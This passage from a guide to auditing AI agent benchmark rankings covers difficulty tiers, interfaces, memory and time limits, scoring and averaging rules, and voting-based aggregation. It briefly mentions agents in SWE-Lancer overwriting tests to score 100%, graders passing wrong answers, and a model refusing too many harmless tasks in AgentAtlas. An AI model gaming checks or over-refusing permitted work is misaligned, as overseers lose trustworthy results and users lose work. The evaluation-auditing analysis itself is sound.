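| None | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | A |
| Simple | 48.0 | 55.2 | 39.0 | B |
| Medium | 72.9 | 70.0 | 72.1 | A |
| Complex | 78.8 | 73.3 | 80.0 | C |

A's first place depends on having both simple and complex tasks in the benchmark.

The auditor should also move the boundaries between tiers, because borderline tasks could often go in either tier. Suppose each tier has 100 tasks and the designers relabel the 20 hardest simple tasks as medium. Of those 20, A solved ten, B solved two and C solved 15. With the same 50/30/20 weights, A's total becomes 73.5, B's 73.75 and C's 70.5. B now wins, although no system's results have changed, because the 20 tasks on which it did badly count for less in the medium tier.

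Finally, the auditor can avoid boundaries altogether by plotting success against a continuous measure of difficulty, such as estimated human time. The measure should not come from the results of the systems in the ranking. A common way to fit a curve for each system is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × d,

where p is the chance of success, d is the difficulty, a is how well the system does at difficulty zero, and b is how quickly its performance falls. The curves for A and B cross at

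d = (a_A − a_B) / (b_A − b_B).

If b is the same for both systems, the curves never cross, and the system with the higher a is ahead at every level. The auditor should plot the actual success rates beside the fitted curves, because this formula allows at most one crossing and real results may have more. Repeating the plot with a second measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps, also helps. If the crossing disappears, it probably depends on how the designers defined difficulty.

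If the curves cross, the auditor should compare the crossing point with the difficulty of the intended work. If nearly all of that work lies on one side of the point, the publisher can name one architecture as the winner for that work. If the work lies on both sides, separate rankings for easier and harder tasks are more useful to a buyer than one overall score.

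## Checking interfaces, resource limits and the features that earn points

A benchmark can favour one system over another even when both attempt the same tasks. One may have some of the scored features built in, have an interface that suits the tasks better, or fit more easily within the memory limit. An auditor can look for these differences in the benchmark's documentation before examining any scores.

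### The App-Bench checklist

In December 2025, AfterQuery's *App-Bench* compared five hosted app builders with five coding assistants, which write code in a terminal or an editor. Each tool had to build six web apps, including a hospital dashboard and a pharmacy system, from written descriptions, with a single prompt per app and no human edits. Two developers tested the apps by hand against a list of 20 to 40 features per app. Each working feature earned one point, and appearance counted only if it stopped a feature from working.

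Hosted builders provide some of these features ready-made. AfterQuery found that builders did well on log-in and basic data storage because of their built-in templates and components, but did poorly on most other features.

| Feature | Hosted builder | Terminal agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-in | Usually ready-made | Has to write it or connect a service |
| Stored data | Usually ready-made | Has to set up tables and connect them |
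| Payments and email | Has to connect outside services | Has to connect outside services |
| Live synchronisation between users | Has to construct it | Has to construct it |
| AI assistant that searches documents | Has to construct it | Has to construct it |
| Separate roles, such as patient and pharmacist | Has to construct them | Has to construct them |

AfterQuery also reduced the builders' head start by giving the coding assistants a starter project and access to Supabase, a hosted database and log-in service, and by having its own staff put the finished apps online.

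| Hosted builder | Score | Coding assistant | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchids | 76.8% | Claude Code | 67.5% |
| v0 | 64.9% | Google AI Studio | 50.3% |
| Bolt | 53.6% | Codex | 38.4% |
| Replit | 35.1% | Cursor | 27.8% |
| Lovable | 25.8% | Gemini CLI | 0.0% |
| Mean | 51.2% | Mean | 36.8% |

Most of the 14-point gap between the means comes from Gemini CLI, which never produced a usable app. AfterQuery ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than the Gemini 3 Pro Preview used in Google AI Studio, so its score of zero is weak evidence against terminal agents in general. The other four assistants averaged 46.0%, about 5 points behind the builders.

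Log-in features could account for a gap of that size. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 151 points, so a gap of 5 percentage points is about eight features. On one of the six apps, a financial dashboard, four of the 23 points were for registration, log-in, log-out and stored accounts. If every app had four such points, the total would be 24, about three times the gap.

But the head start may not help much against a strong terminal agent, since Claude Code earned all four of those points on the dashboard. It probably matters more for weak tools on hard apps. On the hospital dashboard, where the average score was 27.6%, some tools got only basic log-in working.

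Templates such as a ready-made log-in page give a platform a head start. This is a real advantage in a ranking of platforms, because the templates help people who want a working app. But if the ranking is meant to compare how well AI systems write code, the points earned this way partly measure work that the vendor's engineers did earlier.

The ban on human help may have hurt the coding assistants too. Many apps failed to run because the tools used outdated commands for Supabase or Next.js, the web framework in AfterQuery's starter project. A developer would normally paste the error message into the tool and ask for a fix.

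### Asking people which app they prefer

In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge apps from Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. The researchers gave each builder 96 prompts, producing 288 apps. Participants tried two apps separately, rated each one, and then compared them side by side. The analysis used 1,071 comparisons from 205 people.

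Firebase won 42.5% of its side-by-side comparisons on ease of use, Bolt 31.7% and Replit 26.0%. Firebase also came first on trust and appearance. However, when the tools were rated separately for ease of use, Replit came first with 3.85 out of 5, then Bolt with 3.81 and Firebase with 3.68. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that only side-by-side comparisons are reliable here. That is hard to accept, because the separate ratings also showed a statistically significant difference between Firebase and Bolt, with Firebase lower.

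The study rewards different things than App-Bench does. Participants judged how an app looked and felt after a short task, while AfterQuery's developers checked whether dozens of features worked. The researchers also moved every app to one shared host, Quome Cloud, so builders got no credit for their own hosting, and added a database by hand where an app needed one.

About a third of each builder's apps failed to appear for participants. The side-by-side analysis left out any pair in which this happened, so it doesn't measure reliability, whereas an app that doesn't run earns no points in App-Bench. Moving the apps to a new host may also have contributed to the failures. Replit's apps varied more in structure than the others and sometimes needed manual work, although they appeared about as often as Firebase's. Quome, the company behind the host, funded the study and employed its authors.

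AfterQuery's earlier benchmark shows how much a tool's rank can change with the qualities a benchmark scores. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 judgements from designers and other professionals, who chose which of two generated sites they would rather deliver to a client. It set out to measure only visual quality, and its prompts excluded log-in. Among the five builders that also appear in App-Bench, Lovable came second and v0 fourth. In App-Bench, v0 came second and Lovable last.

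The tests were more than three months apart, and the error margins for Lovable and v0 overlap in UI-Bench, so the scored qualities may explain only part of the change. Bolt's lead over Replit is more robust, as it appears in App-Bench, UI-Bench and the side-by-side comparisons by Ortiz and colleagues.

### Scoring more than finished work

Scoring how an agent behaves can also change a benchmark's ranking. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested eight models on 1,342 short written scenarios. In one part, the model had to choose the right next step, such as acting, asking a question or requesting confirmation. In another, it had to identify the mistake in a record of an agent's work. A third part tested whether it would still do a harmless task when a document or tool result contained a malicious instruction.

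No model came first on every measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.95 on both choosing steps and identifying mistakes, but only 0.28 on continuing with harmless tasks, because it refused too many of them. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.91, 0.82 and 0.98 on the same three measures.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn that this run is illustrative and does not support a stable ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the scenarios and the correct answers, and no human-checked sample was available. Haiku comes from the same developer, so shared habits could have helped it. Removing the list of possible mistakes from the prompt also lowered every model's score on that part by 14 to 40 points.

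### Screen control or terminal access

People often cite OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks on a Linux desktop, as a test of whether AI can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short script can do. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample, so the percentages involve some judgement.

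Systems that can run code can therefore gain an advantage on almost half the benchmark. Epoch AI notes that such systems score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the screen. This advantage is fair in a ranking of how well systems get computer work done, but not in one of how well they operate graphical software.

OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks, shows a similar pattern. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the benchmark's main official baselines typically use screen actions alone. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model does everything through terminal commands, including taking screenshots and moving the mouse.

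| Model and setup | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, official | 47.5% | 13.9% | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official | 62.7% | 27.3% | $13.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.40 |

On partial credit, the older GPT-5.5 in CUAWright slightly beats GPT-5.6 Sol in the official setup. Besides the terminal, CUAWright adds a file system where the model can save notes and write its own tools. In CUAWright without the file system, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 55.5% partial credit, less than in the official setup. The CUAWright runs also left out three of the 108 tasks, and part of Sol's lower cost comes from a price cut.

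Using a terminal can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and automatic checks. The command-line agents had to use a ready-made set of commands for each application and could not edit files directly. The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent passed 48.2% despite using the newer GPT-5.5.

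The main problem was missing commands, as the original set could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers had the missing commands added, the command-line agent passed 69.3% of the tasks and overtook the screen agent. They describe this result as a diagnostic upper bound, because whoever supplies the commands would not normally know what the checks look for. Still, the winner depended heavily on how complete the command set was.

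The gap in scores between two interfaces may be small if both offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared screen control with a text-based programming interface on four kinds of task, such as finding a route through a 3D building, keeping the model and the available operations the same. The scores differed by at most four points, and each interface scored higher on two of the four kinds of task. These tasks are very different from office work and the scores have no error margins, but the results are consistent with the available operations mattering more than the choice between screen and text.

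The tasks still have to be possible through both interfaces. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents on AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark of 116 tasks. Their best command-line agent solved 71.8%, and the best screen agent they could rerun solved 69.3%. They then created 45 tasks that suit the command line, such as listing every app with permission to see the phone's location. The command-line agents solved 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, and the screen agents solved 22.2% to 33.3%.

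Gu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks leave out such requests because their designers had touchscreens in mind. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the 45 tasks a neutral sample. Tasks that require the camera or freehand drawing would favour the screen agents just as strongly. The two groups of agents also used different models, so the interface explains only part of the gap.

An auditor should list the operations each task needs and check which interfaces provide them. If an interface lacks a necessary operation, the task tests the designers' choice of interface more than the agent's ability to use it.

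### Memory limits

Coding agents install software and run tests, so their scores can depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the most generous had no limit.

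The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Two separate effects contributed to this:

- Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success rates stayed within noise (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.
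- Above three times, errors fell by only 1.6 points more, but success rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now install large packages and run test suites that needed a lot of memory.

A tight memory limit can favour one way of working over another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many data-analysis packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

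The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

Anthropic did not compare single agents with teams, but the same mechanism could affect the two differently. Suppose a project's test suite needs 3 GB of memory and the limit is 4 GB. A single agent can run the tests, but three agents running them at once would need 9 GB and crash. They could take turns, but would then lose some of the speed that is a main reason for using a team.

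Anthropic suggests setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. An auditor should repeat that check for each architecture, because a cut-off that doesn't affect a single agent may still stop a team of agents.

### Time, tokens and attempts

Equal time limits also affect architectures differently. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares screen agents with Claude Code on 343 desktop tasks. The screen agents passed more tasks but averaged 288 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 622 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Code averaged 141. A three-minute limit would cut off the average run of either screen agent but not that of Claude Code. Step limits can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues describe a four-page diagram task in which screen agents ran out of steps partway through, while command-line agents created the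 pages and shapes directly.

For teams, the result depends on whether the limit applies to total work or elapsed time. Suppose a job takes a single agent 60 minutes. If three agents divide it evenly and coordination adds 20% to the total work, they do 72 minutes of work between them and finish in 24 minutes.

| Limit | Single agent | Team of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes on the clock | Runs out of time | Finishes |
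| 65 minutes of work, added across agents | Finishes | Runs out |

A token limit works like the second row if every agent uses tokens at the same rate. It can also hurt a model that reasons at length before acting, because it may run out of tokens while pursuing an approach that would have worked.

Counting only the best of several attempts favours erratic tools. App-Bench gave every tool three attempts at each app and counted the highest score. In AfterQuery's own example, a tool that scores 25, 0 and 30 points out of 40 receives 30. A tool that scored 24 every time would lose to it under this rule but win on the average, 24 to 18.3. AfterQuery found that coding assistants were more erratic than builders.

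### Controlling for cost

Removing all resource limits favours systems that use more resources. If a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt and can recognise a correct answer, five attempts raise its chance to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a ranking that shows only success rates, this system appears to have a better architecture, even though the underlying agent is no better and the system may cost five times as much.

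Early in the development of AI agents, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy. The practice has spread slowly. None of the 15 agent benchmarks that Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited makes efficiency a main score.

Costs can differ far more than scores. In the OSWorld 2.0 results that Lu, Lee and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort earned 68.3% partial credit at $28.40 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol in CUAWright earned 67.9% at $4.40. If cost doesn't count, Opus 5 ranks first by 0.4 points, at more than six times the price. Adding a planning agent and a checking agent to CUAWright raised Sol's cost to $5.30 without improving its score.

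An auditor can't work out from these averages what Opus 5 would score with $5 per task. Stopping its runs at $5 would leave many tasks unfinished, while a version set up for that budget might plan less and finish more. The evaluator has to rerun the systems with the lower budget, and tell them the limit if they can adjust to it.

### Rescoring the features and changing the budget

To test a checklist, the auditor should mark each scored feature as either required by the user's goal or merely supplied by some architectures, then recalculate the scores without the second group. A feature the user needs belongs in the first group even if a builder supplies it ready-made. For instance, a hospital dashboard needs log-in, so removing the points for it would be unfair to builders.

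The auditor should describe the user's goal in a sentence or two and label each feature by whether that goal requires it, with the same precautions as for task types. A feature should not count as necessary just because it is in the prompt. App-Bench's prompts list every feature that earns a point, so an auditor using that standard would never remove any. The auditor should also reword items that assume a particular design. For example, "the app keeps bookings after a restart" is fairer than "the app uses the platform's database".

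Another option is to score whole tasks that a user would do in the app. *Vibe Code Bench* does this with 964 workflows, which a browser agent carries out in the finished apps. Its results also suggest checking whether each system has a browser for testing. Models that tested their own apps while building them tended to score higher (r = 0.72), so a system without a browser may start at a disadvantage.

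In the three-system example, suppose A, B and C each build an app for booking meeting rooms. The office needs 28 of the 40 features on the checklist. The other 12, such as a visitor counter and a choice of colour themes, come ready-made with C. The designers give each system a budget of $10, and the auditor repeats the test with $2.

| Features scored | Budget | A (single agent) | B (team of agents) | C (app builder) |
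| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 | $10 | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) |
| The 28 required | $10 | 21 (75%) | 24 (86%) | 18 (64%) |
| The 28 required | $2 | 19 (68%) | 14 (50%) | 18 (64%) |

C wins on the full checklist only because of the 12 features the office doesn't need. Without them, B wins with the larger budget and A with the smaller one. The publisher should report results for both budgets, since an office that builds one app a year and a company that builds thousands may reasonably choose different systems.

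## Checking the scoring and averaging rules

Two systems can swap places in a ranking if the publisher counts half-finished answers as failures or uses a different kind of average. If the publisher has kept the systems' outputs, an auditor can test how such rules affect the ranking without rerunning the systems.

### Whether a pass means success

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its checks cover whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a passing score means that the system solved the task, and whether the publisher discloses known weaknesses. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had tasks with shortcuts or no solution, and seven had unreliable scoring. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark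 of website tasks. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" to a question whose answer was 63 minutes, and the grader marked it correct.

Some scoring faults favour one kind of system. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. This rule favours a harness that gives up early over one that keeps trying and sometimes makes a wrong change. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could run scripts that overwrote the benchmark's tests, and so score 100% without solving anything. A system that can only submit a patch could not do this.

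Weak tests don't always favour anyone. Suppose a system really solves a share p of the tasks, and a share f of its wrong answers also pass. Its score is then

p + f × (1 − p).

Weak tests pass some wrong answers. If they pass the same fraction for every system, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. For example, suppose system A solves 50% of the problems and system B solves 48%. If the tests pass a tenth of each system's wrong answers, A scores 55.0% and B scores 53.2%. But if they pass a fifth of B's wrong answers and still only a tenth of A's, B scores 58.4% and ranks above A. An auditor therefore needs to know whether this fraction differs between architectures.

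*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes, and repaired the program that reads the test results. Ranks changed for 41% of the agents on Lite (18 of 44) and 24% on Verified (11 of 45), though no agent moved more than three places. Agentless follows a fixed pipeline, while the OpenHands agent chooses its own steps. With both using the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless lost seven of its 122 passes on Lite and OpenHands lost three of its 125. On Verified, each lost six. This is only slight evidence that weak tests favoured the fixed pipeline.

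In a later study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found many more wrong patches. They wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran, then had a language model invent plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place. The two systems differ in both model and harness, so the result doesn't show which of these made TRAE's patches more likely to fail the new tests.

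To check for this kind of bias, the auditor can take a random sample of passing outputs from each architecture, examine them by hand or with stronger tests, and compare the failure rates. The stronger tests need checking too, because a test written around the reference solution may reject a correct patch that works differently.

### Partial credit and refusals

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring for the questions about code in its Coding Agent Index, which average about ten criteria each. Suppose one system meets nine of ten criteria on every question, while another meets all ten on half of the questions and seven on the rest. The first system leads by 90% to 85% with partial credit, but trails by 0% to 50% under the new rule. All-or-nothing scoring suits work in which one mistake spoils the result, while partial credit suits work that a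 person will finish.

The index also has a rule for safety refusals that can favour some harnesses. If a model refuses a task and the attempt ends there, the attempt scores zero. Some coding agents instead switch to another model, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other. This is fair for ranking products but misleads readers who want to compare models. The firm reports how often refusals block each system, so an auditor can work out the largest possible effect on its score. A blocked rate of 2%, for example, can have lowered the score by at most 2 points.

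### What each average rewards

Suppose the designers of the three-system example also test A, B and C on five task types, with the following percentages.

| | A (single agent) | B (team of agents) | C (app builder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large apps | 60 | 95 | 65 |
| Redesigns | 58 | 90 | 65 |
| Web pages | 59 | 40 | 65 |
| Small features | 61 | 45 | 70 |
| Command-line jobs | 57 | 40 | 10 |
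| Arithmetic mean | 59.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| Geometric mean | 59.0 | 57.3 | 45.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 59.0 | 53.3 | 31.2 |
| Median | 59 | 45 | 65 |

B has the highest arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number. A point counts the same on each of the five types of work, so B's high scores make up for its low ones. This average suits a buyer who divides work evenly among the types and wants as many jobs done as possible.

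The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. Doubling a score from 10 to 20 raises the result as much as doubling one from 40 to 80, so the geometric mean favours consistent scores, and A wins. A single zero makes the result zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) avoids this by replacing zeros with 10⁻⁹, but a system with two perfect scores and one zero would still get only 0.001 out of 1.

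The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, notes that each score's effective weight is proportional to 1/s², where s is the score. One more point on command-line jobs would therefore raise C's harmonic mean about 42 times as much as one more point on web pages.

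The median is the middle score. C has the highest median, and still would if it failed every command-line job. The median summarises typical performance well, but it is a poor guide for anyone who can't tolerate a complete failure in one area.

These differences are often smaller in practice. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, ranked 26 models with each of the three means, and no model moved more than three places. But in *PRISM-VLM*, switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean moved some of the 42 models by up to ten places. The choice of mean matters most when systems have uneven strengths, which is likely when their architectures differ.

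### When ten tasks decide the score

SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents try to make existing software run faster. Its score for one task is the speed-up an agent achieves divided by the speed-up from an expert's reference patch. The final score is the harmonic mean

498 / Σ (1 / max(SR, 0.001)),

where SR is the score on one task. Matching the expert adds 1 to the sum in the denominator. Being twice as fast as the expert adds 0.5, a saving of half a unit, and no result can save more than one. But an SR of 0.001 or less adds 1,000, more than 498 perfect matches put together.

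In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined eight systems that all used the OpenHands harness with different models. The worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each system's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task carried a third of the weight. If the model's patch for that task had merely matched the expert's, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

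The benchmark counts a failed patch as no change to the program, so the penalty depends on how much the expert sped the program up. If the expert doubled the speed, a failure scores 0.5. If the expert made the program 500 times faster, a failure scores 0.002 and adds 500 to the sum.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a minimum of 0.5 per task, so that one bad result could add at most 2.

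| Model | Official rank | Rank with a minimum of 0.5 | Tasks faster than the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |

Six of the eight systems changed rank. Chen and colleagues don't argue that 0.5 is the right minimum. The official rule has a reasonable justification: if each program took one second with the expert's patch, the harmonic mean would compare total running times, and someone waiting for all 498 programs would spend most of the time on the few slow ones. The rule is harder to defend as a measure of how often an agent writes fast code.

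### Treating tasks as voters

Averages are hard to interpret when they combine scores in different units, such as success rates and running times. An alternative is to rank the systems on each task and combine the rankings, treating each ranking as a ballot in an election. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight procedures for this. The table shows their results for the five task types above.

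| Procedure | What it rewards | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Most first places | B and C tie |
| Borda | Best average rank | C |
| Dowdall | Good ranks, with extra credit near the top | C |
| Threshold | Fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Surviving as the system with the worst Borda score drops out each round | B |
| Condorcet | Beating every rival on more tasks than it loses | None |
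| Copeland | Most wins minus losses against individual rivals | All three tie |
| Minimax | No heavy defeat by any one rival | B and C tie |

No system wins under the Condorcet rule because the comparisons form a cycle. A beats B on three of the five types, B beats C on three, and C beats A on four.

The choice of procedure also has large effects on real leaderboards. When Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 entries on GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. Plurality left 25 of the entries tied, so it is little use for ranking entries below first place. All eight procedures also ignore the size of each gap. C's 5-point lead over A on large apps counts as much as B's 35-point lead, and a 0.1-point lead caused by noise would count just as much.

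### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule is free of serious faults. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three systems and three tasks, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- A system that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
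- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule produces a complete ranking from any possible set of task rankings.

Pairwise majority, which puts one system above another if it wins on more tasks, fails the last condition because it can produce cycles. Average rank fails the third, and a vendor could exploit this. Suppose B's vendor also enters D, a weaker version of B that scores 80, 75, 35, 40 and 30 on the five task types. D loses to B on all five, and the scores of A, B and C stay the same. Under the Borda rule, a system gets one point for each rival it beats on each type. Before D entered, C led B by 6 points to 5. Afterwards B leads C by 10 to 8, because D beats C on three types.

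Something similar happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

Average rank is harder than the arithmetic mean to manipulate in another way, by training a model on the benchmark's own tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. A typical model would need training on 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties.

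Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, and D's entry would not change the arithmetic means of A, B and C. But those means depend on the spread of scores on each task. Zhang and Hardt tested this by imagining that part of a task's answer key was random. This narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on the average. They searched for the combination of these changes that would alter the overall ranking most.

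The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the ranking could change. Across seven real benchmarks and three artificial ones, the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96. The searches looked for the worst case and could make an answer key almost entirely random, so ordinary revisions would usually change the ranking less. But even with at least half of every answer key intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has varied tasks, could move by 45% of the ranking's length. A benchmark that covers many kinds of work will therefore tend to have an unstable overall ranking, and making its tasks more alike would only hide the disagreement.

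*Beyond Arrow* is more optimistic, because Arrow's last condition requires a rule to cope with every imaginable set of rankings, and real ones have more structure. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues describe three patterns under which pairwise majority gives a consistent order (for the first two, with an odd number of rankings):

- The systems fit on a line, such as from small to large, and each ranking has one favourite point on it, with systems doing worse the further they are from that point.
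- Any set of systems divides into two groups, with every ranking placing one whole group above or below the other.
- Any two rankings disagree about at most one pair of systems.

The test of these patterns used results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and combined measures such as accuracy and speed within each subject. At least one pattern held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations of models and measures. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 93.65% of all cases, so it often worked without the patterns. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, that figure fell to 80.84%.

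An auditor can compute the pairwise results and, if they form a cycle, check whether one system still beats every other. If none does, the publisher can report the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. For A, B and C, that group contains all three, so there is no overall winner.

### Equal weights in a composite index

The Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to its three benchmarks, which cover project changes, command-line jobs and questions about code. These may not be equally important to a particular buyer.

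Equal weights also treat a point on one benchmark as worth a point on another, even though the benchmarks score success differently. A successful project change earns 70% to 100% of the credit for its task, while a successful command-line job earns all of it. A system that succeeds at 60% of both would score between 42 and 60 on the project benchmark and exactly 60 on the command-line benchmark. The benchmark with the largest gaps between systems also has the most influence on the ranking, although all three have the same official weight.

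Suppose system X leads system Y by 12 points on command-line jobs and trails by 5 on each of the other two benchmarks. With equal weights, X wins by (12 − 5 − 5) / 3, or about 0.7 points. If command-line jobs have weight w and the other two share the rest, X's lead is

12w − 5(1 − w) = 17w − 5.

The two systems tie when w is 5/17, or about 29%. Equal weighting puts w just above that point. Weighting every task equally would lower w to 66/322, or about 20%, and Y would win by 1.5 points.

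*Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a study of how to compare optimisation programs, notes that weighting groups, tasks or runs equally measures different things, so evaluators must state their weighting rule before interpreting a ranking. The publisher of a composite index should choose the rule before seeing the results. If the component scores appear beside the total, readers can calculate the weights at which any two systems would tie.

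## Recomputing the ranking under other defensible choices

The checks on tiers and averages changed one rule at a time. But a benchmark's designers make many choices, and changing two together can affect the ranking differently from changing either alone. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the auditor recomputes the ranking under every combination of choices they consider defensible and records how often the order changes.

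### Writing down the alternatives first

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every design choice that could affect the ranking, from the mix of tasks to the type of average.
2. For each choice, write down the alternatives that a reasonable designer could have picked for the same claim, with a reason for each.
3. Sort the alternatives by whether they need only the outcome matrix, the systems' saved outputs or new runs.
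4. Recompute the ranking for every combination.
5. Report each system's range of ranks and the share of combinations in which it comes first.

The second step should come before anyone sees the recomputed results. An auditor who already knows that the geometric mean puts a favourite system first can easily think of reasons to use it. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) point out that readers can't check when researchers made their choices. They suggest publishing the plan in advance and replacing the methods' names with labels such as "Method A" until the analysis is finished. An auditor of a public leaderboard has usually seen the official ranking already, so it helps to take the alternatives from other benchmarks or from a colleague who hasn't seen the scores.

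The third step determines the cost.

| What the auditor needs | Choices it can test |
| --- | --- |
| The outcome matrix | Tier weights, type of mean, which tasks or sources to include |
| Saved outputs | Partial credit, stronger tests, a different AI judge |
| New runs | Harness, memory limit, time or token budget |

Choices in the first row take almost no extra work. Three weightings, two means and two harnesses produce 12 rankings but need only two sets of runs, one for each harness. Adding a second memory limit would double the number of runs.

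Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested a choice from the second row on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. Yorke kept 500 prompts and two models' answers fixed and varied the judge's instructions in three ways, which made eight setups. GPT-4.1 mini's score against o3-mini ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, where 50 is a tie. It was slightly below 50 in all four setups that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and above 50 in the other four.

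Yorke also repeated every setup unchanged. The default setup's score moved by about one point between runs, compared with a drop of 4.1 points when the judge gave only a verdict. Without the repeats, nobody could tell how much of that drop was random. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance and repeating each one.

### A grid of six rankings

In the three-system example, suppose the auditor accepts three tier weightings (50/30/20, equal thirds and 70/20/10) and two means (arithmetic and geometric). That makes a grid of 3 × 2 = 6 cells, and the auditor can compute all of them from the outcome matrix alone.

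The arithmetic totals are the same as before. A weighted geometric mean uses the weights as exponents and multiplies the results. With weights of 50/30/20, it gives:

- A: 90^0.5 × 60^0.3 × 30^0.2 = 64.0
- B: 80^0.5 × 62^0.3 × 45^0.2 = 66.1
- C: 95^0.5 × 55^0.3 × 15^0.2 = 55.7

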